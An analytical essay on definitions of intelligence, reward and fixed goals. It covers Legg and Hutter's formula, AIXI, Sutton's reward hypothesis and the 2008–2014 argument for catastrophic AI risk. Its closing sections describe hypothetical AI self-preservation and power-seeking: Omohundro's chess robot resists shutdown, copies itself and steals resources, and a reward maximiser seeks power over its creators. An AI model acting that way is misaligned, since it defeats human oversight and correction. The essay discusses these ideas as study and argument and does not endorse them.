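# Definitions of intelligence and whether a fixed goal limits an agent

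## What definitions of intelligence say about goals

Definitions of intelligence differ in how they treat goals. Under some, an agent is intelligent if it achieves the goals it already has, whatever they are. Others are based on how efficiently an agent learns new skills, and a few require it to form its own goals. Psychologists were arguing about related questions by 1921, and computer scientists later adopted many of their definitions when defining machine intelligence.

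Suppose a machine's only goal, which never changes, is to compute as many digits of pi as it can. It is extremely good at this, and teaches itself engineering to design faster computers, finance to pay for them, and enough psychology to persuade landowners to sell it sites for them. If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, this machine is plainly highly intelligent, however odd its goal. But one might also think that it lacks something intelligent people have, because it can never ask whether the digits are worth having.

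An *agent* is a system that observes and acts, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. AI researchers often represent how well an agent is doing by a *reward*, a number the agent receives at each step. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) propose measuring intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They use rewards because a machine, like an animal, may not understand instructions. An experimenter cannot tell an animal what its goal is, so she guides it with something like food. Legg and Hutter also note a drawback of this method, which is that an animal that fails the test may be unable to solve the task or may never have found out what the task was.

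A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The pi machine's final goal is digits, and its instrumental goals are computers and money. One person runs to stay healthy and another because she loves running, and an observer who sees them run once cannot tell which is which. A *fixed goal* is a final goal that the agent's own learning and reasoning do not change, though someone else might change it, for instance by reprogramming the agent.

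### Five things that "having goals" can mean

People can mean at least five distinct things when they say that an agent "has goals" or "sets its own goals".

- *Taking a goal as given.* A driverless taxi goes to the address that the passenger typed in. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that such vehicles need considerable autonomy in carrying out their tasks, because they have no time to consult a human before swerving to avoid an accident. That autonomy covers how the car drives. The passenger still picks the address.
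- *Deriving subgoals.* A woman who wants to be at her brother's wedding works out that she has to book a train, and that before booking it she has to find her bank card. She has acquired two instrumental goals since breakfast, and her final goal has not moved.
- *Goal inference*, which is working out an objective that someone else has set but not stated. A dinner guest rubs her arms and the host shuts the window.
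- *Goal revision*, which is changing a final goal that one already has. A man who has lived for winning at tennis becomes a father and finds that he no longer much cares who wins.
- *Goal formation*, which is coming to have a final goal that nobody supplied. A teenager goes along to a pottery class to keep a friend company and comes home wanting to make pots, for no further reason.

Goal revision and goal formation are harder to identify than these examples suggest. Perhaps the tennis player always wanted a life that felt worthwhile, and first tennis and then the child were ways of getting one. Perhaps the teenager wanted to enjoy herself and discovered a new way to do it. Under these descriptions, neither changed or gained a final goal, and both only derived subgoals. How much people revise and form goals therefore depends on how abstractly their final goals are described, and any definition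 that requires either process needs a rule for how abstract those descriptions should be.

In later disputes about intelligence, people often switch from one of these meanings to another. One person says that a chess program sets its own goals because it decided by itself to go after the bishop, and another replies that it has no goals of its own because its programmers chose winning for it. Both are right, since the first is talking about subgoals and the second about goal formation. A more serious mistake is to treat goal inference as goal revision. A salesman may understand that his customer wants to spend as little as possible without sharing that aim, and understanding it may well help him sell her the expensive model. So even if a clever machine would know what people meant, that alone does not show that it would act accordingly.

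The pi machine's own goal is fixed, but it can take a goal as given, derive subgoals and infer people's goals with any degree of skill. Its reasoning cannot lead it to revise its own goal or form another. Whether it lacks some intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes revising and forming goals.

### What psychologists answered in 1921 and 1986

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium called *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, with contributions from fourteen leading investigators. Thorndike, as a convenience, defined intellect as the capacity to respond well, as judged by "truth or fact". This definition doesn't mention goals, so an agent with any goal could meet it. But Thorndike considered it unwise to spend much time separating intelligence sharply from persistence, interest in mental activity, or moral and aesthetic tastes. He thought people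 would agree in perhaps ninety per cent of cases on whether a behaviour mainly involved intellect, character, skill, taste or temperament, but might agree very seldom if they tried to make the division absolute.

Among the other contributors, Colvin equated intelligence with the capacity to learn, and was willing to credit it to animals that learn only by trial and error. Rudolf Pintner defined it as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations. L. L. Thurstone's contribution to *Intelligence and Its Measurement* divided intelligent behaviour into inhibitive capacity, analytical capacity and perseverance, two of which sound more like strength of will than reasoning. But Colvin wanted to keep character separate from intelligence, and called for a separate test of it. He had found many students at Brown University whose test results did not match how they did in college, often because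 of other qualities.

William Stern, the psychologist who introduced the IQ, defined intelligence as "general adaptability to the new problems and conditions of life". According to Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet test, Ernst Meumann objected that this gives no clue for judging the value of different kinds of adaptation. The objection bears on goals because adapting well requires a standard of success, and Stern's definition doesn't supply one. Legg and Hutter face the same problem when they discuss tests for animals. They observe that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

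Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 survey in 1986, asking twenty-four experts to define intelligence. In *Intelligence*, a reference article that compares the two surveys, Urbina and Dillon (2024) report that sorting the twenty-four definitions took a framework of fifty-five categories and combinations of categories. Some theorists stressed biology, others cognition, and others motivation and goals. Urbina and Dillon think experts may have come to disagree more since 1921.

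Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, say that learning and adaptation remained important from the first survey to the second, and that metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself, was new in the second. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* finds good agreement that the purpose of intelligence is adaptation to the environment, which abstract thought, judgment and learning could all serve. The experts therefore shared a theme, but they never agreed on a definition, and Meumann had already found that theme inadequate. It does not settle which goals count. Neither does the definition Edwin Boring offered two years after the first survey, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, that intelligence as a measurable capacity is whatever the tests measure. Sternberg and Kaufman call that definition empty and circular.

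Some conceptions of intelligence outside Western psychology include good ends. Sternberg and Kaufman describe a Confucian view that emphasises benevolence and doing what is right. They also review research in which Chewa adults in Zambia considered cooperativeness and social responsibility important to intelligence. The Zimbabwean word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in social relationships. These traditions also value cognitive skill, but someone brilliant and harmful would fit their conceptions of intelligence less clearly than Thorndike's.

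In a more recent survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in fields from language technology to neuroscience which of ten criteria mattered for their own use of "intelligence". They drew the criteria from an earlier collection of 72 definitions and other literature. Of the 303 researchers who completed the survey between November 2024 and January 2025, about 86 per cent chose generalisation, about 83 per cent each chose adaptability and reasoning, and 55 per cent chose goal achievement, which the questionnaire explained as accomplishing defined objectives and optimising for specific tasks. No criterion concerned choosing or forming goals, so respondents who thought that essential had to add it in a free-text box. The 35 people who described extra criteria mostly mentioned other things, such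 as social and emotional traits. The survey therefore shows moderate support for goal achievement as part of intelligence, but not how many researchers would have chosen goal formation had it been listed.

### McCarthy's definition and Sternberg's

The best-known short definition of intelligence within AI comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. His *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck, since a rich person may get more of what they want than a poor person without thinking any better. The draft of his 1988 lecture, *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, already gives the aim of AI as machines more capable than humans at solving problems and achieving goals.

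McCarthy's definition does not specify where the goals come from. His description of planning programs suggests that he pictured the goal as an input, at least for the machines of the day. Such a program starts with general facts about the world, facts about the particular situation and a statement of a goal, and works out a strategy. Under his definition, an agent that forms its own goals would not count as more intelligent for doing so, except where that helped it achieve something.

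McCarthy answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not depend on human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. He also refused to treat "Is this machine intelligent?" as a yes-or-no question. In his view, intelligence involves many mechanisms, and a program that has some of them is "somewhat intelligent". Someone who thinks intelligence includes forming goals could accept all this and count goal formation among the mechanisms that the pi machine lacks.

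Sternberg's definitions started close to McCarthy's and later came to include forming plans and goals. *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2005) treats intelligence as the ability to reach one's goals in life, within one's society and culture. The summary does not include choosing those goals. The definition printed under his name in Cambridge University Press' *Can We Define Intelligence* (2016) leaves goals out and lists kinds of thinking that help a person learn from experience and deal with an environment. *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* (2018) describes the ability to formulate, execute, evaluate and, if necessary, reformulate plans for one's life. *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the ability to "formulate, strive for" and, as far as circumstances allow, achieve one's goals.

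The change from plans to goals matters because the pi machine reformulates its plans whenever a supplier fails or a cheaper site comes on the market, but it has never formulated its goal. The 2019 wording therefore seems to exclude it. This is uncertain, because "formulate" could mean forming a goal from nothing, choosing one that a culture offers, or putting into words what one already wanted. Not all psychologists care who sets the goal, either. The definition in *Intelligence and Creativity* is about how effectively the actor pursues goals, whether the actor or other people set them.

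Sternberg's 2018 article also discusses harmful goals. Sternberg notes that average IQs rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century while climate change, violence and widening inequality went unsolved. He argues that conventional intelligence serves bad ends as readily as good ones, and names Stalin and Hitler alongside Mandela and Martin Luther King. He therefore includes wisdom, which he defines as using one's abilities and knowledge for a common good, as an integral part of successful intelligence. He adds that wisdom cannot serve dark ends "by definition". This limits his argument, because a gifted tyrant who isn't successfully intelligent in Sternberg's sense still has every ability that made him dangerous, and Sternberg still calls those abilities conventional intelligence.

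Some definitions treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals, while others also include motives and ends. Both views were in print well before writers set out the argument for catastrophic AI risk between 2008 and 2014, although Sternberg's explicit wording about formulating goals came later, in the 2019 summary. The AI risk argument assumes that a machine can be extremely capable and still keep a goal that harms people. Some definitions of intelligence seem to rule out such a machine, so it matters whether they describe what capable machines must be like or only which machines their authors would call intelligent.

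## 2007: intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

The best-known attempt to draw a single definition from all this disagreement is Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). It gathers some 70 definitions, about half from psychologists and the rest from AI researchers, dictionaries and professional groups. Legg and Hutter noticed that these definitions often describe intelligence as a property of an individual agent that interacts with an environment, relate it to the agent's success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

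The one-sentence definition does not mention learning or understanding. Legg and Hutter left them out because an agent without them would achieve less, so a measure of achievement already covers them. But the sentence also leaves out some ideas from the definitions they collected. The AI researcher Nakashima had defined intelligence as processing information properly in a complex environment, where the standards for "properly" are not available beforehand and the system acquires them as it goes along. That comes close to goal formation, which the one-sentence definition does not include.

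### The formula

Six months later, in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter expressed the sentence mathematically. In their set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if she is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, but if the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes her guess.

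An agent's *universal intelligence*, Υ, is its expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π stands for the agent, not the number. μ stands for an environment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where this total can never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The sign Σ means a sum over the infinitely many environments that a computer program could describe.

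Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each additional bit of its complexity, K(μ). K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A long random string usually has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string can print it.

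This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, and intelligence tests count that as correct, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that expect simple patterns to do better on average, so they give simple environments more weight. A complex environment is not necessarily difficult, since it could give the full reward whatever the agent does.

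IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low under this definition because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue cannot do anything in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment μ as possible and gives each the weight 2^(−K(μ)). It discards those that conflict with its observations. Before each action, it considers everything that could happen in the remaining environments and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Υ adds up reward over the same environments with the same weights, so AIXI maximises Υ.

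AIXI gets the top score by construction, because Hutter had designed a ranking of agents to reflect the equations for AIXI, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from that ranking. The score is therefore not independent evidence that the formula captures intelligence. No one can build AIXI, because it would require knowing K and then searching an unmanageable number of possible futures. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but acknowledges that it is more a formal definition than an algorithm.

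### Whose goals count

Legg and Hutter require an agent to have a goal. They allow that an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would make no practical difference. They say that building the goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal, so they set the goal through reward instead.

The agent's goal is then always to get as much reward as possible, and Legg and Hutter accept that this goal is in a sense fixed. They don't think it limits the agent much, because anything can earn reward. A dog may only want treats, but a trainer can use them to get it to roll over, fetch or sit. A fixed goal of this kind makes an agent more flexible, since it will take up any task that someone rewards. The pi machine's goal is fixed differently, because it concerns one particular outcome in the world.

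In the formula, reward is part of the environment. Two worlds that differ only in what they reward count as different environments with different goals. Υ therefore scores an agent on the goal set by each environment, not on any goal of the agent's own. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification, because rewards do not come from the universe. When someone touches a hot stove, for example, the pain arises inside her. They say a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they fold that system into the environment for convenience. They would not give the agent complete control of it, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

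Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The simplest rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons, the next for computing digits of pi, and the most complex for making profitable trades in a small market. A learner that pursues reward does fairly well in all three, losing a little in each while it works out what is rewarded. A specialist can alternate between buttons and do nothing else. A third agent is as able as the learner, but its only goal is to compute digits of pi, and it ignores reward.

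| Environment | Weight | Learner | Specialist | Pi machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 1/2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Digits of pi | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Market | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.725 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The learner's total is 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.075, or 0.725. The pi machine comes last, well below a device that only presses two buttons in turn, even though it could have matched the learner in every environment. It may even have worked out which button presses are rewarded, then gone back to computing digits of pi. Under the full formula it would still score below the learner, but somewhat higher than in this example, because it would get some reward by accident and would pursue reward wherever that helped it compute digits.

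In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a more extreme case, AIXI's "twin sister", which minimises expected reward. Minimising reward perfectly is as hard as maximising it, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. But this agent gets the lowest score of all, below even an agent that acts at random.

So an agent with one fixed goal about the world also scores lower on the standard measure of goal achievement, for reasons other than incompetence. Someone who thinks the pi machine is superbly intelligent can appeal to Legg and Hutter's sentence, if "goals" means the agent's own goals, but not to their formula. The sentence is also closer to what Nick Bostrom and others needed when they based the argument for catastrophic risk on goal achievement between 2008 and 2014.

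If each agent were scored on its own goals, an agent that wanted only to sit still would succeed in almost every environment and get a very high score. The formula avoids this by scoring all agents on the same tasks. But it then gives no credit for forming goals, which was one of Weinbaum and Veitas's criticisms of it in 2015.

### Computability and the reference machine

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think researchers should likewise keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for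 better approximations to it. One could sample environments at random and replace K with a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to turn the definition into a practical test.

This reply seems right as far as it goes. An uncomputable definition can still settle what we mean by intelligence, and the result for the pi machine does not depend on calculating the scores precisely.

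The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty, because complexity depends on which computer runs the programs. Switching computers changes K by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. But changing K by a constant multiplies or divides an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but Leike and Hutter showed how badly it can distort the measure.

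Suppose AIXI's first action would be to press the left button. An environment could give no reward, ever, to an agent that starts with the left button, and the maximum reward forever to an agent that starts with anything else. If the weights are chosen so that this environment counts for 99.9 per cent of the total, AIXI scores close to zero and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter use a related construction to show that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence, a concession that is unusually credible because Hutter invented AIXI.

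Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are unnatural, but a natural one is hard to define. We could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter also discuss Markus Müller's attempt to derive natural machines from how easily machines can simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

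Because each environment contains a goal, choosing the reference machine also means choosing which goals matter most. If the digits environment had a weight of 1/2 and the buttons environment 1/4, the learner would score 0.7, the pi machine 0.4 and the specialist 0.25. The pi machine would overtake the specialist although neither had changed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the proposal's attempt to relate intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematical definition.

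### Whether reward can express every goal

A measure that sets goals through reward can test an agent only on goals that reward can express. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward), believes reward can express every goal. His 2004 *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives.

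In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed the bolder hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social intelligence, all serve the maximisation of reward. An animal that maximises its food intake needs to see well, remember where it buried things and outwit its rivals, so one simple reward could give it reason to develop many abilities. The reward hypothesis is about what goals are, whereas this one is about where abilities come from, and either could be true without the other. Slides also titled *Reward is Enough*, from a McGill University course, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better slogan, which would leave open what form the goals take.

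In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that maximising one number could produce some of these abilities, including learning and imitation, but they object that animals and people pursue several things at once. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal is driven by hunger, thirst, pain and a liking for company, not by reproduction alone. These drives work on different timescales, since an animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours. Silver and colleagues suggest adding such goals up with fixed weights, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that some good compromises are not the best option under any set of fixed weights. A single number also cannot represent a strict priority, where no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another.

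They also argue that an agent that receives separate signals for food, safety and company can learn about all of them, including those that hardly matter to it at the moment. If its priorities change, it can adapt almost immediately. An agent that has seen only the total of these signals has to start learning again. This suggests that an agent trained on one number will cope badly if someone gives it a new goal, but it does not show that a fixed goal makes an agent unintelligent.

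Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles on those histories. The preferences must meet four standard conditions from decision theory:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
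- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed, at the same odds, with a third option.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

When these four conditions hold, some reward always expresses the goal, namely the amount by which each step improves the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything the agent has done. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if a fifth condition also holds. This condition requires the value of a history to equal the reward for its first step plus a discounted value for the rest.

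Goals that break one of the conditions are easy to find. For example, a woman's goal of wearing a different coat on Tuesday than on Monday breaks the fifth, because whether the blue coat is right on Tuesday depends on what she wore the day before. Giving the agent a memory of Monday solves this. Legg and Hutter's environments can already base rewards on the whole history, so Υ can accommodate this sort of goal.

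Goals with a limit attached are harder to express as a single reward. Suppose a taxi firm wants the shortest possible journeys while keeping average energy use at or below 10 units. Route A takes 30 minutes and uses 10 units, while route B takes 20 minutes and uses 12. The firm prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose that half of all journeys must use route C, which takes 40 minutes and uses 6 units. Mixing C with A gives an average of 35 minutes and 8 units, and mixing it with B gives 30 minutes and 9 units. Both mixes are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express the firm's goal. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

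The theorem's implications for Sutton's hypothesis depend on whether preferences like the taxi firm's count as proper goals. Bowling and colleagues say their result assumes that people can express all goals and purposes rationally. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this assumption excludes some goals, such as those involving values that a person cannot compare. A judge, for example, might be unable to rank justice against mercy. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the assumption also excludes biological drives, because an animal needs enough water and warmth but does not need to maximise either. A reward of 1 for staying within safe limits and 0 for leaving them would seem to capture much of that, so the argument is strongest where several needs compete under uncertainty.

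The answer also depends on what "goal" means. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if a goal is a specific pattern of behaviour, a reward of +1 for each matching action and −1 for any other will always express it, so the hypothesis is trivially true. Even a reward that fits a goal perfectly doesn't specify what the goal is about. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that reward alone does not determine what a reward of "7" means. In the digits environment above, the learner and the pi machine both earned 0.8, although the learner's goal was reward and the pi machine's goal was digits.

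Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, drop the assumption that AIXI must pursue reward. Their version can maximise any of a wide class of *utility functions*, which assign a value to each possible history of actions and observations. They do this partly for safety. They cite an argument that maximising reward would lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards its creators chose, so they want an agent whose final goal a user can specify. Earlier researchers had proposed particular alternatives, such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they value surprise.

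The generalisation raises a problem about death. Some of the environments that AIXI considers stop producing observations at some point, and one interpretation is that the agent dies. With reward this is simple, because a dead agent collects nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an environment with two actions, where the first gives a reward of 1 and the second gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. For other utility functions, someone has to decide what a history that breaks off is worth. An agent that wanted to finish a cathedral might not mind dying the day after, but one that wanted to keep a garden alive would. Wyeth and Hutter also explore treating the agent as ignorant of the missing future.

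A version of AIXI with a goal about pi is therefore at least mathematically sound, provided that the goal can be stated in terms of what the agent does and observes. It would pursue that goal as well as possible but could still score badly on Υ. Wyeth and Hutter do not propose a new measure that would score it on its own utility, and it is hard to see how one would work, because utility has no natural unit. There is no obvious way to compare one agent's success with digits of pi to another's success with cathedrals.

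### Sutton's argument about language models

In September 2025 Sutton used the goal definition to argue that large language models are not intelligent. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence", quoted McCarthy's definition with approval, and said that something without goals is only "a behaving system". He argued that language models imitate what people would say and get no feedback in normal use on whether they said the right thing, whereas for a reinforcement learner the right thing to do is whatever gets it reward.

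Patel answered that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next *token*, or piece of text. Sutton said this was not a substantive goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive. Patel then raised models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, one of which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a model seems to have the goal of getting the problem right. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, and that these models are in some way given that goal. But he thought mathematics was a special case, closer to computation than to learning how the world works.

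That concession weakens the argument considerably. If training can give a model the goal of finding a proof, then language models can have goals, and Sutton's objection applies mainly to those that have only learned to predict text. Wyeth and Hutter observe that reinforcement learning still plays an important role in training the most advanced systems. Sutton could reply that the reward stops when training ends and the model no longer learns from what happens to it, but that is an objection about learning, and an agent that has stopped learning may still have a goal.

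Patel's summary of the strongest case for Sutton's view is about learning on the job and doesn't mention goals. One reply in the discussion around *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* is that a larger system built around a language model could keep learning even if the model did not. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is easier to reconcile with McCarthy's view that intelligence comes in degrees.

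Legg and Hutter's formula also would not support the claim that language models have no intelligence, because it depends only on how much reward an agent earns, not on what goes on inside it. Legg and Hutter say that even an absurdly large look-up table would be intelligent if it performed well enough in enough environments. A language model that could read a record of its past actions and rewards and use it to choose better actions would count as somewhat intelligent, whether or not it had a goal in Sutton's sense.

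Sutton's requirement also allows many different goals. When Patel asked what reward a general agent should have, Sutton replied, "The reward function is arbitrary." It might be winning for a chess player or getting nuts for a squirrel, though he thought there should also be some reward for understanding the environment better. An agent can therefore have a goal in Sutton's sense without having chosen it or being able to change it. The pi machine has a goal and acts on the world to achieve it, so its fixed goal would not stop Sutton from calling it intelligent.

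## 2008 to 2014: the argument for catastrophic risk adopts the goal-achievement definition

Writers who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe also came to treat intelligence as something that can serve any goal, but the statistician I. J. Good made the oldest part of their argument without mentioning goals. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He believed that human survival depended on building it early.

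Later writers were much more worried about whether the machine would be docile. Put together, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. It improves itself, or designs successors, until machines are far more capable than people.
3. The final goal of such a machine could be almost anything, including something that takes no account of people.
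4. Almost any final goal would give the machine reason to keep that goal, to stop anyone from turning it off and to acquire resources.
5. People could not stop a machine that capable, so it could take what they need to live, or kill them because they might interfere.

The first two steps come from Good. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued for the fourth in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom added the third in 2012. The three men did not all mean the same thing by intelligence.

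### The explosion without a definition of intelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's reasoning as a series of premises that there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human, then machines more intelligent than any human, and then machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed that a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could interrupt this progression. For this argument he measured intelligence only by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious or really understand anything.

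This assumes a single scale that ranks mice, people and machines. Chalmers accepted that someone might deny there is one, so he also stated the argument for any capacity that can amplify itself, meaning that an agent with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Skill at designing AI systems is an obvious candidate. If people can build a system with more of this skill than they have, that system can build one with still more, and any abilities that correlate with the skill, perhaps in science or persuasion, will grow too. There would then be reason to worry about what the machines could do, even for someone who doesn't call any of this intelligence.

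The argument depends heavily on the word "proportionately", though. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of design skill and their first machine scores 110. If every machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the twenty-fifth scores over 1,000. But if each gain is half the size of the last, the scores go 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120, even though every machine still designs a better one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that the growth assumptions behind the explosion lack support, and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not provide it. This disagreement is about how machines improve, so changing the definition of intelligence would not resolve it.

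### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007) brought goals into the argument with *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in print in 2008. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He said he did not care what the goal was or how the system was built. His definition refers to the system's own goals, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula scores agents on goals set by their environments.

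Omohundro's example was a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could then play no chess. It would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot seeks money for chess books and tutors, and resists anyone adding checkers to its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

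Bostrom later complained that the word "drive" suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have good reason to file their tax returns, whatever else they want from life, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The robot's resistance to being switched off is likewise an instrumental goal, which the robot can have without fearing death or enjoying power.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

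In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to given ends without judging the ends. His *orthogonality thesis* treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. His examples of goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, making paperclips, and calculating digits of pi forever, which is very nearly the pi machine's goal.

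Bostrom used "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers think rationality rules out certain goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, since the man could still be superb at predicting and planning, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

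Bostrom gave the same answer about morality. Even if there are moral facts that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on, a machine might plan very well without the faculty needed to understand them fully. He could also appeal to David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, but he did not rely on it. If some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might still have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring them.

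Bostrom chose this definition because he wanted to predict what machines would do, and a machine can be powerful without meeting a philosopher's standard of reason. The choice seems justified, but it makes part of the thesis true by definition. If intelligence is only skill at finding means, then having more of it does not by itself favour any end. The definition does not settle whether a highly skilled system with an arbitrary final goal could exist. Perhaps, for instance, nothing can learn to predict and plan that well without also coming to want knowledge for its own sake.

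Armstrong took up that question in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He thought "intelligence" had too many connotations and preferred "efficiency", but kept the old word because it was well established. He also said the orthogonality thesis is literally false. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will not get much done. He therefore defended a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

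Part of Armstrong's case rests on AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximiser. Armstrong pointed out that if a reward is paired with any measurable goal, AIXI will pursue that goal better than almost anything else could. Strictly, though, AIXI's final goal is still the reward. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 work comes closer to what Armstrong needed, because it lets AIXI maximise other utility functions.

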